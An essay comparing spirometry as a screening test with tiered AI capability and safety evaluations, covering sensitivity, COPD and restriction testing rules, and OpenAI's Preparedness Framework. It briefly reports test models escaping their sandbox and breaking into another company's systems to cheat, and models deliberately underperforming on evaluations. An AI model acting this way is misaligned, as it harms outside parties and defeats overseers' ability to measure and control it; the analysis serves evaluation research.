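# Spirometry as a First-Line Screen, and Whether Tiered Screening Suits AI Capability and Safety Evaluations

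## What spirometry measures, what AI evaluations measure, and how screening tests are judged

Spirometry is a breathing test that measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Doctors use it more than any other test of lung function, and a family practice can run it with inexpensive equipment. The result is enough to diagnose some lung conditions, but for others an abnormal result is only a reason to refer the patient to a specialist laboratory for a more expensive test.

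Companies that build the most capable AI models also use both cheap and expensive tests. Before releasing a model, they try to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some tests are question sets that a computer can run and grade by itself. Others need a team of specialists or a large group of volunteers.

A *screen* is a cheap test given to many cases to decide which of them get a more expensive *confirmatory test*. Spirometry and AI evaluations are worth comparing because of how people use a screen's result. They can use it to *flag* a case for more testing or precautions, without treating the result as conclusive. They can also use it to *certify* a case, treating the result as enough to declare the condition present or absent.

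### The breathing test

The patient sits upright wearing a nose clip, fills the lungs completely, closes the lips around a mouthpiece and blows out as hard as possible until no more air comes out. *Standardization of Spirometry 2019 Update* (Graham, Steenbruggen and colleagues, 2019) tells the operator to ask for a "blast" and keep coaching throughout. A blow normally ends when the exhaled volume has barely changed for a second, or after 15 seconds. The patient does this at least three times, and an adult usually no more than eight. The two best readings of each measure should be within 0.15 liters of each other.

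The two most important measurements in spirometry are *FVC* (forced vital capacity), the total air exhaled in one full forced breath, and *FEV1*, the amount exhaled in the first second. Doctors divide FEV1 by FVC to get a ratio. *An Approach to Interpreting Spirometry* (Barreiro and Perillo, 2004) gives the example of a patient who exhales 2.0 liters in all but only 0.5 liters in the first second, for a ratio of 25 percent. A healthy adult's ratio is typically 70 percent or more and falls slowly with age.

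A low ratio points to *obstruction*, in which air leaves the lungs too slowly, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which is common among smokers. In *restriction*, the lungs hold too little air, for instance because scar tissue has stiffened them. FEV1 and FVC then fall together, so the ratio stays normal or rises.

A low result for a tall man of 25 may be normal for a short woman of 80, who has much smaller lungs, so the laboratory compares each patient with healthy people of the same age, height and sex. The American Thoracic Society's *ATS GUIDELINES Bundle* sets the *lower limit of normal* at the 5th percentile of that healthy group, or 1.645 standard deviations below its average, so about one healthy person in twenty falls below it on any given measure. Because the limit is based only on healthy people, it doesn't give the chance that a patient is ill. *ERS/ATS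 technical standard on interpretive strategies for routine lung function tests* (2022) therefore advises doctors to use clinical expertise and allow for uncertainty when interpreting every result.

A spirometer cannot measure *residual volume*, the air left in the lungs after a person blows out as much as they can, because that air never passes through the mouthpiece. *Total lung capacity*, or TLC, is the air a person can blow out plus the residual volume. Suppose that two patients each blow out 3 liters. The first has 1 liter left, so the lungs hold 4 liters when full. The second has 3 liters left, trapped behind narrowed airways, so the lungs hold 6. Their FVC is the same, but only the first patient may have small lungs. To tell them apart, a laboratory has to measure the residual volume, for example by seating the patient in a sealed cabin and recording pressure changes, or by having the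 patient breathe a tracer gas such as helium. Barreiro and Perillo therefore send patients with suspected restriction for these measurements before making a definite diagnosis. Better coaching would not remove the need for them, because even a perfect blow leaves the residual volume unmeasured.

### The AI tests

*Capability evaluations* test whether a model can do a dangerous thing. Safety or *behavioral evaluations*, sometimes called alignment evaluations, test whether it misbehaves, for instance by deceiving its users or ignoring limits they have set. A model can have one problem without the other. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a model may obediently help a criminal, or may break rules without being able to do much damage. A model can also have both problems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking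 an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still be able to comply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading developers, therefore separates two kinds of test in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Maximal capability evaluations test the upper limit of what a model can do, usually before the developer adds safeguards. Safeguard evaluations test what a user can still get out of the model once the safeguards are in place.

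Developers compare the results with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the published policies of twelve developers and found that many describe the kind of person they worry about. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI refers to "novice" actors. These thresholds are defined much more loosely than the lower limit of normal, which is calculated from measurements of large numbers of healthy people. Zhang points out that the policies often leave terms like "low skilled" and "well-resourced" undefined.

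The cheapest way to look for a dangerous capability is an automated question set. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research, including reading figures and manipulating DNA sequences. For another set, virologists with doctoral-level training wrote 322 questions about the practical know-how of running a virology laboratory. Anyone with access to the model can repeat such a test and get comparable numbers. Agent tasks, such as the hacking exercises in Cybench, need more preparation because the model gets tools and has to work through many steps. Zhang counts both question sets and agent tasks as automated assessments and thinks neither captures the back-and-forth of real misuse well.

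In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that automated benchmarks can overstate a model's ability because they tend to use tasks that are easy to specify, grade and train for, and can understate it because they run on small budgets and short time limits. They propose adding long, messy real-world tasks, with people studying a few attempts closely. In their first trial, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with only one human intervention, which was avoidable.

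Expert *red-teaming* costs more. Specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model, changing their approach as they go. The findings depend a good deal on who the specialists are and what resources they have, and can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team reports for rarely including a baseline, a measure of what the same people could have achieved with an ordinary web search.

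*Uplift trials* supply that baseline. Researchers give one group of people the model and leave another group with the internet alone, then compare how well the two do. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with web search. Such trials are slow and awkward to run. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the known difficulties: recruiting participants, making the tasks realistic, and having enough people for the statistics to show anything. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

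### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Judging a screen requires comparing it with a *reference standard*, the test or definition that counts as the right answer. For restriction, this is TLC measured in the laboratory. In an invented example, 100 breathless patients all get both spirometry and the laboratory test, and 20 of them have restriction. These figures are not estimates of spirometry's real accuracy.

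| | Restriction present | Restriction absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen flags | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Screen clears | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the screen flags, here 18 of 20, or 90 percent. The other two patients are *false negatives*, or misses. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the screen clears, here 64 of 80, or 80 percent. The remaining 16 are false alarms.

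Both figures are calculated from patients whose true condition is known, but a doctor with a new patient has only the screen's result and so needs to read the table across its rows. Of the 34 patients the screen flagged, 18 have restriction, which gives a *positive predictive value* of 53 percent. Of the 66 it cleared, 64 are free of restriction, which gives a *negative predictive value* of 97 percent. A flagged patient is therefore only slightly more likely than not to have restriction, which is too uncertain for a diagnosis but a very good reason to order the laboratory test.

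Predictive values also depend on *prevalence*, the share of people who have the condition. If only 10 of another 100 patients have restriction, a screen exactly as good as before would flag 9 of the 10 true cases and 18 of the 90 others. The positive predictive value drops to 9 in 27, or 33 percent, and the negative predictive value rises to 72 in 73, almost 99 percent, only because fewer patients have restriction. Even a useless screen that cleared all 100 patients would have a negative predictive value of 90 percent, so a high value is not in itself a good reason to skip the second test.

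For AI, the cases are models, and a true case is a model that has reached the capability threshold. The same arithmetic applies, but most of the numbers it needs are missing. Filling in the table would take many models that had been through both the cheap test and the expensive one, and expensive tests are rare. It is also unclear which expensive test should be the reference standard. CSIS reports that non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a trial with 153 participants in a physical laboratory, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A flag from the cheap test would count as a hit if the first trial were the reference standard, but as a false alarm if the second were. Adding questions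 to a written test makes the score more precise but still doesn't measure laboratory skill, much as spirometry doesn't measure residual volume.

### Certify or flag

A test may be able to show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, or the reverse. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that AI evaluations can show only that a capability is present. A model that completes a task can do that task, but one that fails may have been given the wrong prompts or tools, or may have underperformed on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that even a success is limited evidence, because the tested task is usually a stand-in for the harmful one.

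*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) appears to take the opposite view of one cybersecurity test, HonestCyberEval, which it classes as a "screening evaluation" in which failure is informative and success is only a weak sign of risk. The two positions can be reconciled because HonestCyberEval simplifies the task and gives the model a great deal of guidance. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, while one that passes may have needed the help. When a test is as hard as the real task, success is informative and failure is only weak evidence of safety. Which result is more informative therefore depends on how hard the screening test is compared with causing the harm. Even on an easy test, though, a model may fail because it was poorly prompted or failed deliberately.

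For harmful behavior, unlike capability, the frequency of the harm also matters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result on a modest-sized test can certify that a fairly common harm is absent, but that no feasible test is large enough to do so for a very rare one. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will almost certainly not show up in a few hundred. Kaur checked eight existing sets of tests and found that they were adequate for frequent harms but fell short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, took a blunter position, somewhat at odds with Kaur's, when he told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

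How much certainty to demand before certifying depends partly on who a mistake would harm. If a doctor misses a patient's restriction, the patient bears most of the harm and may well come back when the breathlessness gets worse. If a developer wrongly clears a model, the harm falls mainly on people outside the company who had no part in the decision. The developer can still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall them because anyone can keep a copy.

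## What spirometry can settle and what it can only flag

Hospital laboratories often give a patient spirometry and a lung-volume test in a single visit, so researchers can count how often spirometry, the cheaper test, is wrong about restriction. In most of these counts, a normal result is good evidence that a patient doesn't have restriction, but a low result is right only about half the time. For COPD, doctors instead use spirometry to confirm the diagnosis, and an even cheaper method to decide who should have spirometry.

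### Spirometry as a screen for restriction

In *How accurate is spirometry at predicting restrictive pulmonary impairment?*, Aaron, Dales and Cardinal (1999) examined the records of 1,831 white adults who had spirometry and a lung-volume test on the same visit to a university hospital laboratory. Using TLC as the reference standard, they found restriction in 225 patients, or 12.3 percent. Spirometry showed a low FVC in 470 patients, but the lung-volume test confirmed restriction in only 41 percent of them. Among the 1,361 patients with a normal spirometry result, 32 had restriction. The table below is derived from these published counts.

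| | Restriction present | Restriction absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low FVC (flag) | 193 | 277 | 470 |
| Normal FVC (clear) | 32 | 1,329 | 1,361 |
| Total | 225 | 1,606 | 1,831 |

Sensitivity is about 86 percent, specificity about 83 percent and negative predictive value about 97.6 percent. Before spirometry, a patient in this group had about a one in eight chance of restriction. A normal FVC cut that to about one in forty, while a low FVC raised it only to two in five. Aaron, Dales and Cardinal therefore concluded that a laboratory can skip the lung-volume test when FVC is normal, unless the doctor already had a reason to suspect restriction. The exception matters because a patient whose X-ray suggests scarred lungs starts with a much higher chance than one in eight.

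Doctors can make the flag stricter by counting only the classic restrictive pattern, in which FVC is low but the ratio of FEV1 to FVC is normal or high. Of the 264 patients in the same records with this pattern, 58 percent turned out to have restriction. False alarms fall from 277 to about 111, but misses rise from 32 to about 72, and sensitivity drops to roughly 68 percent. The 40 or so extra misses are people with both restriction and obstruction, whose FVC and ratio are both low. A yes-or-no flag also loses information, since the chance of restriction rose steadily as FVC fell further below 80 percent of its *predicted* value, the average for comparable healthy people.

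Two of the three researchers later helped to write a rule for deciding who needs the expensive test. Glady, Aaron and colleagues (2003), in *A spirometry-based algorithm to direct lung function testing*, set it out in terms of two spirometry results:

1. Compare the patient's FVC with the predicted value. If it is 85 percent of predicted or more, stop.
2. If FVC is lower than that, look at the ratio of FEV1 to FVC. If the ratio is below 55 percent, stop.
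3. Otherwise, measure lung volumes.

The first cut-off sends on some people whose FVC is only slightly low, which adds tests but reduces misses. In the second step, a ratio below 55 percent means the airways are badly narrowed, so the low FVC is more likely due to trapped air, which the patient cannot breathe out, than to small lungs.

Glady and colleagues developed the rule on 259 consecutive patients at a large hospital and then tested it on 265 others. It had a sensitivity of 96 percent and a negative predictive value of 98 percent, and it performed about as well in the second group as in the first. Using it would have spared 48 to 49 percent of patients the lung-volume test and lowered costs by 33 percent. The percentage drop in costs is smaller than the drop in lung-volume tests because every patient still has spirometry. The savings come from patients whose doctors had already referred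 them for lung-volume tests, so in this setting a negative screen cancels a test that a doctor had requested.

The rule does less well with patients who have both a low FVC and obstruction. Khalid, Morris and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spirometry to Rule Out Restriction*, applied it to 517 such patients, 75 of whom had restriction. It missed eight of the 75, a sensitivity of 89 percent. They proposed a different formula, which divides the ratio as a percentage of its predicted value by FVC as a percentage of predicted. Lung volumes are measured only if the result is below 1.11. This formula missed four of the 75, with about the same number of false alarms. However, Khalid and colleagues had fitted it to other patients from the same hospital, which gave it an advantage, and a difference of four patients could easily be due to chance.

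One of their sample patients shows how the two rules can disagree. The patient's FVC was 70 percent of predicted and the ratio was 59 percent, so the Glady rule calls for measuring lung volumes. The ratio was 78 percent of its predicted value. Dividing 78 by 70 gives 1.11, which just reaches the newer formula's cut-off, so under that formula the patient would go home without the test. At the time, a lung-volume test cost about $288 on average in the United States.

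Most people tested in workplace screening feel well, and few have restriction. To reduce unnecessary referrals, De Matteis, Iridoy-Zulet and colleagues (2016), in *A new spirometry-based algorithm to predict occupational pulmonary restrictive impairment*, returned to the hospital data behind the Glady rule and chose much stricter cut-offs. Their rule flags a worker only if FVC is below 70 percent of predicted and the ratio is at least 70 percent. Specificity reached 96 percent, but sensitivity fell to 71 percent. In a simulated workforce where 10 in 1,000 workers have restriction, the rule flags about 7 of them and about 40 workers without it, so only 15 percent of flags are correct.

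De Matteis and colleagues suggest that employers could use the rule to exclude restriction accurately. This seems too generous to a test that misses three cases in ten. Most cleared workers would be free of restriction, but so would 99 percent of this workforce without any testing. The missed workers might go on breathing whatever is damaging their lungs. The study also used hospital patients and a simulation, not an actual workforce.

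Sensitivity was even lower in *Accuracy of spirometry in the diagnosis of pulmonary restriction* (2007), which covered 520 patients. Among the 357 without obstruction, spirometry detected only 42 percent of those who had restriction. The published figures imply that about 20 percent of the 357 had restriction and that a normal result lowered the chance only to about 13 percent, which few doctors would consider low enough to cancel a test. The normal values for spirometry and for lung volumes came from different sets of equations, and a mismatch between the two might explain some of the misses.

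The same study shows why a low FVC misleads when the airways are obstructed. FVC averaged 57 percent of predicted in the 22 obstructed patients whose low FVC was a false alarm for restriction, and 59 percent in those who really had restriction, so no FVC cut-off could have separated the two groups. Residual volume did differ, averaging 126 percent of predicted in the false alarms and 78 percent in the true cases.

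Sensitivity for restriction therefore ranges from 42 to 96 percent, depending on the cut-off, the patients and the equations for normal values. A laboratory that wants to skip the second test when the screen is normal should first check the screen against lung volumes in its own patients. Glady and colleagues checked their rule this way, which earned it some trust, but Khalid and colleagues found a weakness when they studied a narrower group.

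### Spirometry as the confirming test for COPD

The Global Initiative for Chronic Obstructive Lung Disease (GOLD) publishes the main international guidance on COPD. Its *Pocket Guide to COPD Diagnosis, Management, and Prevention* (2025) requires spirometry for the diagnosis. The patient first inhales a *bronchodilator*, a drug that relaxes the muscles around the airways, and then does the test. A ratio of FEV1 to FVC below 0.7 confirms COPD if the patient also has suitable symptoms or a history of exposure to something like tobacco smoke. The patient takes the drug first because obstruction in COPD is persistent, so a ratio that recovers fully after the drug suggests a condition other than COPD.

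Spirometry can confirm COPD because doctors define the disease partly by a ratio that spirometry measures. It can only flag restriction, because doctors define restriction by total lung capacity, which spirometry cannot measure. Most AI capability thresholds are like restriction, since the screening test doesn't measure what defines them.

When COPD is defined by the ratio, spirometry can hardly be wrong about it, but the cutoff may be in the wrong place. The ratio falls as healthy people get older, so experts still argue over whether to use 0.7 for everyone or the lower limit of normal for the patient's age.

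Spirometry before a bronchodilator can also show which patients need a second test after the drug. Testing both before and after takes longer than testing once, and GOLD used to rely on the second result. In *GOLD Science Committee recommendations for the use of pre- and post-bronchodilator spirometry* (2025), Singh, Stockley and colleagues reviewed the evidence and changed the advice. If the ratio is normal before the drug, the doctor can usually rule out COPD and stop. If it is low, the patient takes the drug and repeats the test, and only the second result can confirm the disease.

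Their review includes figures from COPDGene, an American study of 10,000 people with a history of smoking, which allow a check on this shortcut. The first test was normal in 4,984 people, so about half could have stopped there. Of those, 301 (6 percent) had obstruction after the drug. The first test detected 4,150 of the 4,451 people with obstruction on the second, a sensitivity of about 93 percent. It also flagged 866 people whose ratio rose to normal after the drug. Singh and colleagues advise doctors to keep following these 866 people, because they are more likely than others to develop lasting obstruction.

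Oddly, a drug that opens the airways made the ratio worse in the 301 missed cases. It released trapped air, which had hidden the obstruction by making the total volume exhaled (FVC) too small. On average, the drug raised FVC by 17.7 percent but the volume exhaled in the first second (FEV1) by only 1.5 percent. Suppose a patient blows out 1.45 liters in the first second and 2.0 liters in all before taking the drug, for a ratio of 0.73. With those changes, the patient blows out 1.47 liters in the first second and 2.35 in all, and the ratio drops to 0.63.

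These missed patients were more breathless and could exercise less than the 866 people it wrongly flagged, so the shortcut overlooks some people who are quite ill. Singh and colleagues accept this because the shortcut saves work, but they advise further tests if the ratio is normal and the doctor still strongly suspects COPD. They also advise repeating the test if the ratio measured after the drug is close to 0.7. Aaron, Dales and Cardinal made much the same exception for restriction. In both cases, testing can end after a normal screen only if nothing else about the patient gives a reason to continue.

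Many doctors diagnose COPD without the spirometry needed to confirm it. Singh and colleagues cite studies from six countries in which 40 to 50 percent of patients with a COPD diagnosis had never had spirometry. In Wales, a quarter of diagnosed patients had post-bronchodilator results that were incompatible with the disease. Some of these people are presumably taking drugs for a condition they don't have, while the real cause of their breathlessness goes untreated.

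### Deciding who gets spirometry

Few health systems could give full spirometry to every adult who might have COPD, so they need a cheaper first step. This could be a questionnaire about smoking and symptoms, or a *peak-flow* test, which uses a small hand-held meter to record only the fastest speed at which a person can blow out.

Researchers compared several orders of testing with data from the Burden of Obstructive Lung Disease study, which gave a questionnaire and spirometry to 9,390 adults aged 40 or over in 14 countries. About 8 percent had moderate or severe COPD. Because everyone had spirometry, the researchers could work out which cases each strategy would have caught. They counted cost in units of ten minutes of staff time, with one unit for a questionnaire or a peak-flow test and four for spirometry before and after a bronchodilator. These are the results for 1,000 people, 80 of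 whom have the disease:

| First step | People sent for spirometry | Cases found | Total cost in units | Units per case found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (spirometry for all) | 1,000 | 80 | 4,000 | 50.0 |
| Short questionnaire | 554 | 70 | 3,216 | 45.9 |
| Broad questionnaire | 802 | 78 | 4,208 | 53.9 |
| Peak flow | 218 | 67 | 1,872 | 27.9 |
| Broad questionnaire, then peak flow | 178 | 66 | 2,514 | 38.1 |

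The broad questionnaire flagged anyone with a cough, wheeze, breathlessness, a substantial history of smoking or dust exposure, or an earlier diagnosis. It missed almost nobody, but using it before spirometry cost more than giving everyone spirometry. Because the questionnaire cost a quarter as much as spirometry, it had to clear more than a quarter of the people to save money, and it cleared only a fifth.

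Peak flow alone took the least staff time per case found. Adding the questionnaire before it increased staff time by more than a third and missed one more case, so a third tier doesn't necessarily save time. Peak flow still missed 13 of the 80 cases, and finding those by giving everyone spirometry would take another 2,128 units, or about 27 hours of staff time for each extra case. It did better with severe COPD, catching 91 to 93 percent of cases while sending fewer than 9 percent of people for spirometry. The people it missed therefore tended to have milder disease, which makes the misses easier to accept.

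Real clinics may not do as well. The researchers took peak flow from an electronic spirometer, with trained staff and strict quality control, rather than from the cheap meters a clinic would use. They also left out the cost of equipment and the patients' time.

CAPTURE, an American screening tool, combines a few questions with a peak-flow test for some patients. The COPD Foundation, a patient organization, reports that when CAPTURE was tested on 4,325 adults in ordinary practices, it caught only 53 of 110 undiagnosed cases of moderate to severe COPD, a sensitivity of 48 percent. It also flagged 479 people without the disease, so about one in ten of the people it flagged had it. The researchers acknowledged in Healio's *Screening tool underperforms in identifying undiagnosed COPD among primary care patients* (2023) that catching more cases would mean more peak-flow tests and more referrals.

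A flag is also useless if nobody follows it up. Martinez, Yawn and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the CAPTURE Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Screening Tool*, randomly assigned 100 primary care practices either to receive their patients' CAPTURE scores or to continue usual care. In each group, between 42 and 46 percent of flagged patients got at least one of five kinds of follow-up, including spirometry, a new diagnosis or a new long-acting inhaler, with no significant difference between the groups. Referrals for spirometry rose by about 10 percentage points, but patients' symptoms and hospital admissions did not change.

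Shawn Aaron, a lung specialist in Ottawa who worked on the restriction studies, suggests in *Early Diagnosis of COPD* (2025) that this happened because practices got the scores after the patient's visit had ended, and most patients had come about something else. The pandemic also interrupted the trial, and the scores seemed to make more difference before it began. The same problem occurs at the next stage. In *Specialist respiratory outreach*, specialists found obstruction in 76 people through spirometry, but a year later only 8 had a COPD diagnosis in their primary care records.

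### Lung disease with normal spirometry

All of these strategies treat the spirometry result as correct, but some people with a normal result have diseased lungs. In *Clinical Significance of Symptoms in Smokers with Preserved Pulmonary Function*, Woodruff, Barr and colleagues (2016) followed 2,736 people, most of them current or former heavy smokers. They used a standard eight-question form to score symptoms in the smokers whose ratio was at least 0.70 after a bronchodilator and whose FVC was normal.

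Half of these smokers had significant symptoms, compared with 16 percent of people who had never smoked. Those with symptoms had an average of 0.27 respiratory flare-ups a year, against 0.08 for smokers without symptoms and 0.03 for people who had never smoked. They also walked a shorter distance in six minutes, and scans showed slightly thicker airway walls. The difference in flare-ups remained after Woodruff and colleagues adjusted for age, weight and other possible explanations, and when they excluded everyone with a history of asthma.

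In the smokers with normal spirometry, the symptom form was somewhat better than FEV1 at predicting who would have a flare-up in the next year. At its usual cut-off it identified 75 percent of those who did, with a specificity of 54 percent, so it was not a strong test either, but it did detect some risk that spirometry had missed. The participants were volunteers and patients referred by doctors, so the study can't show how common this condition is among smokers in general.

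Normal spirometry ruled out COPD by definition in the smokers with symptoms, but it did not show how to treat them. Doctors were already treating many of them. About 43 percent said that a health professional had told them they had COPD, and 42 percent had recently used an inhaled bronchodilator. Woodruff and colleagues note that no evidence supported the treatment.

Emphysema, the destruction of the tiny air sacs in the lungs, can also appear on a scan before spirometry becomes abnormal. *Findings on Thoracic Computed Tomography Scans and Respiratory Outcomes* found more emphysema in smokers without COPD than in healthy participants, and the amount rose with the severity of COPD. Across the whole group, people with emphysema were more likely to report coughing, wheezing and breathlessness, even after the researchers adjusted for FEV1. Woodruff and colleagues found no more emphysema in smokers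 with symptoms than in those without, but they compared smokers with other smokers, so both findings can be right.

Spirometry can also miss asthma, because the airways narrow during an attack and may be normal by the time the patient reaches the clinic. A doctor who still suspects asthma can order a *challenge test*, which uses the same spirometer but provokes the narrowing. The patient inhales rising doses of a substance such as methacholine, which makes sensitive airways tighten, and repeats spirometry after each dose. A fall in FEV1 of 20 percent counts as a positive result. The bronchodilator test is less useful than doctors once hoped, because many people with COPD also improve after the drug, and Singh and colleagues conclude that it distinguishes poorly between the two diseases.

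### Whether finding disease early helps

Even an accurate screening test is worth running only if the result helps someone. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises on preventive care, recommends against screening for COPD in adults without symptoms. Its 2022 statement, *Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, reaffirms the panel's 2016 decision.

The panel's main objection was that it found no study that directly tested whether screening people without symptoms made them healthier or helped them live longer, and no treatment trial in such people. The questionnaires it reviewed were about as accurate as one would expect of a cheap first step, with sensitivities of 67 to 90 percent and specificities of 25 to 73 percent.

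The closest evidence came from people who were already ill. In a trial of 16,590 people with fairly symptomatic moderate COPD, a combination inhaler cut the yearly rate of flare-ups by 29 percent, but most participants had less than one a year to begin with. Thirteen trials of exercise, education and similar programs showed no consistent benefit. An observational study linked starting a long-acting bronchodilator to about 50 percent higher odds of a serious cardiovascular event. A bad spirometry result does not reliably persuade smokers to quit, and doctors should be helping them quit regardless of the result. *Screening for Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, the version of the statement in the medical journal JAMA, rates the likely benefit as no greater than small and the harm as at least small, mainly because screening takes time that clinics could spend on other care.

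The advice does not apply to anyone who tells a doctor about a chronic cough, phlegm, wheezing or breathlessness. The panel also did not review evidence on people at very high risk, such as workers with known exposure to harmful dust or fumes and people with alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited disorder that makes COPD more likely.

A Canadian trial, led by Aaron and published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, studied people who had symptoms but no diagnosis. According to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *World-first trial shows benefits of finding, treating undiagnosed asthma and COPD*, the team called random phone numbers and asked whether any adult in the household had unexplained breathing problems. Nearly 27,000 people with symptoms completed questionnaires, and those most likely to have asthma or COPD had spirometry. Spirometry found one of the two diseases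 in 595 of the 2,857 people tested, or 21 percent.

The team then randomly assigned 508 of them either to a lung specialist and a trained educator or to their usual primary care. Empendium's *Early Diagnosis and Treatment of COPD and Asthma* reports that those who saw the specialist made 0.53 healthcare visits a year for breathing problems, compared with 1.12 in the usual-care group. Their FEV1 rose by 119 milliliters, compared with 22 under usual care. Quality of life improved in both groups, by 10.2 points with the specialist and 6.8 with usual care, on a scale where a four-point change is large enough for a patient to notice.

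This is good evidence for treating such people properly, but weaker evidence for going out to find them. Everyone in the trial got a diagnosis, and the doctors in both groups knew the spirometry results, so the trial compared two kinds of care after diagnosis. Aaron has said that patients improve as long as they get a diagnosis and treatment, and the usual-care group did improve. But without a third group that stayed undiagnosed, nobody can tell how much of that improvement would have happened anyway. People often join studies when their symptoms are bad, and some would have felt better a year later regardless.

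Aaron writes that the team made more than a million calls to find the patients, at a cost of over 450,000 Canadian dollars, or more than 750 dollars per case before the cost of spirometry. He is now testing a cheaper method, in which people who notice symptoms fill in an online questionnaire and get a referral if they score high enough.

The trial and the Task Force deal with different people, so they don't really contradict each other. Newer guidance mostly keeps this division. Practice Nurse, a British journal, summarized GOLD's 2026 edition in December 2025 and described spirometry for people mostly without symptoms as expensive and yielding few new diagnoses. GOLD instead includes a procedure for *case-finding*, which means looking for the disease among people who have symptoms or are at high risk. *Web-Based COPD Risk Self-Assessment Identifies a High-Risk Group*, from April 2026, also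 notes that several guidelines advise against screening with spirometry but favor active case-finding.

GOLD's 2027 report, which its leaders presented in November 2026, encourages earlier diagnosis. *COPD's Old Narrative Is Outdated, GOLD Leaders Say in 2027 Update* (Joszt, 2026) reports their view that doctors diagnose COPD too late and think of it too narrowly as a smokers' disease. The new report revises the definitions of early and mild COPD and expands the advice on CT scans. *What's New in the 2027 GOLD Report for COPD* (Smith, 2026) describes the report's six types of *pre-COPD*, a label for people who have symptoms or lung damage but no obstruction yet.

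If doctors start looking for pre-COPD, normal spirometry will reassure them less, since people with pre-COPD have a normal ratio by definition. Whether treating them would help is still unknown. In a *Q&A* on the new report, Singh (2026) says the revised wording should encourage trials of treatment before the lungs suffer major damage. The Task Force looked for this kind of evidence and could not find it.

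## How AI developers order cheap and costly evaluations

AI developers have written rules much like Glady and colleagues' rule, in which cheap automated tests help decide whether a model gets a more expensive one, but the developers don't report how often the rules are wrong. Some developers compare a model's scores with levels that might indicate danger, while others compare the model with one that has already been thoroughly tested.

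### OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangerous abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and *Critical* if it creates a kind of threat with no real precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

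The procedure has four steps:

1. OpenAI decides whether the framework covers the model. It covers every frontier model planned for outside release, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and existing models that OpenAI is about to offer in a significantly different way, for instance by publishing the weights. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, decides.
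2. Staff run the *scalable evaluations*, a set of automated tests, on every covered model. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.
3. The advisory group receives the scores in a report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them.
4. The group decides what to do next. It can find that the model has reached a capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a *deep dive*, which may include expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or work by outside evaluators.

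If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. The group can therefore certify a model from the screen alone, without a specialist examining it, though it may still order a deep dive.

A deep dive is also optional after a flag. The group can accept the automated result and go straight to safeguards, which makes sense if an earlier model already required them and they are in place. The group has the same discretion when automated scores suggest that a model may be at or near Critical. This is more surprising, because a mistake there would do the most harm and a second test might be expected to be compulsory. The group then advises OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

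OpenAI's framework also calls for periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests are working. OpenAI wants tests with "high precision and high recall," the machine-learning terms for positive predictive value and sensitivity. Measuring recall requires deep dives on models that the screen has cleared. If only flagged models got them, OpenAI would learn how many flags were false alarms but not how many models the screen had wrongly cleared. The framework doesn't specify how often to do deep dives or how many should go to cleared models.

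The main reason for relying on automated tests is speed. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that testing has to keep up. Johannes Heidecke, its head of preparedness, said that automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The first models released under the new procedure were o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reported that the advisory group found both below High in all three categories.

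This procedure is in some tension with OpenAI's view of its own tests. Much like Barnett and Thiergart, OpenAI regards the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, yet a finding of "not High" is a claim about the most the model can do. OpenAI tries to narrow the gap by testing versions of the model that rarely refuse, with the best tools available. It also says it accounts for the remaining uncertainty, but it gives no fixed margin.

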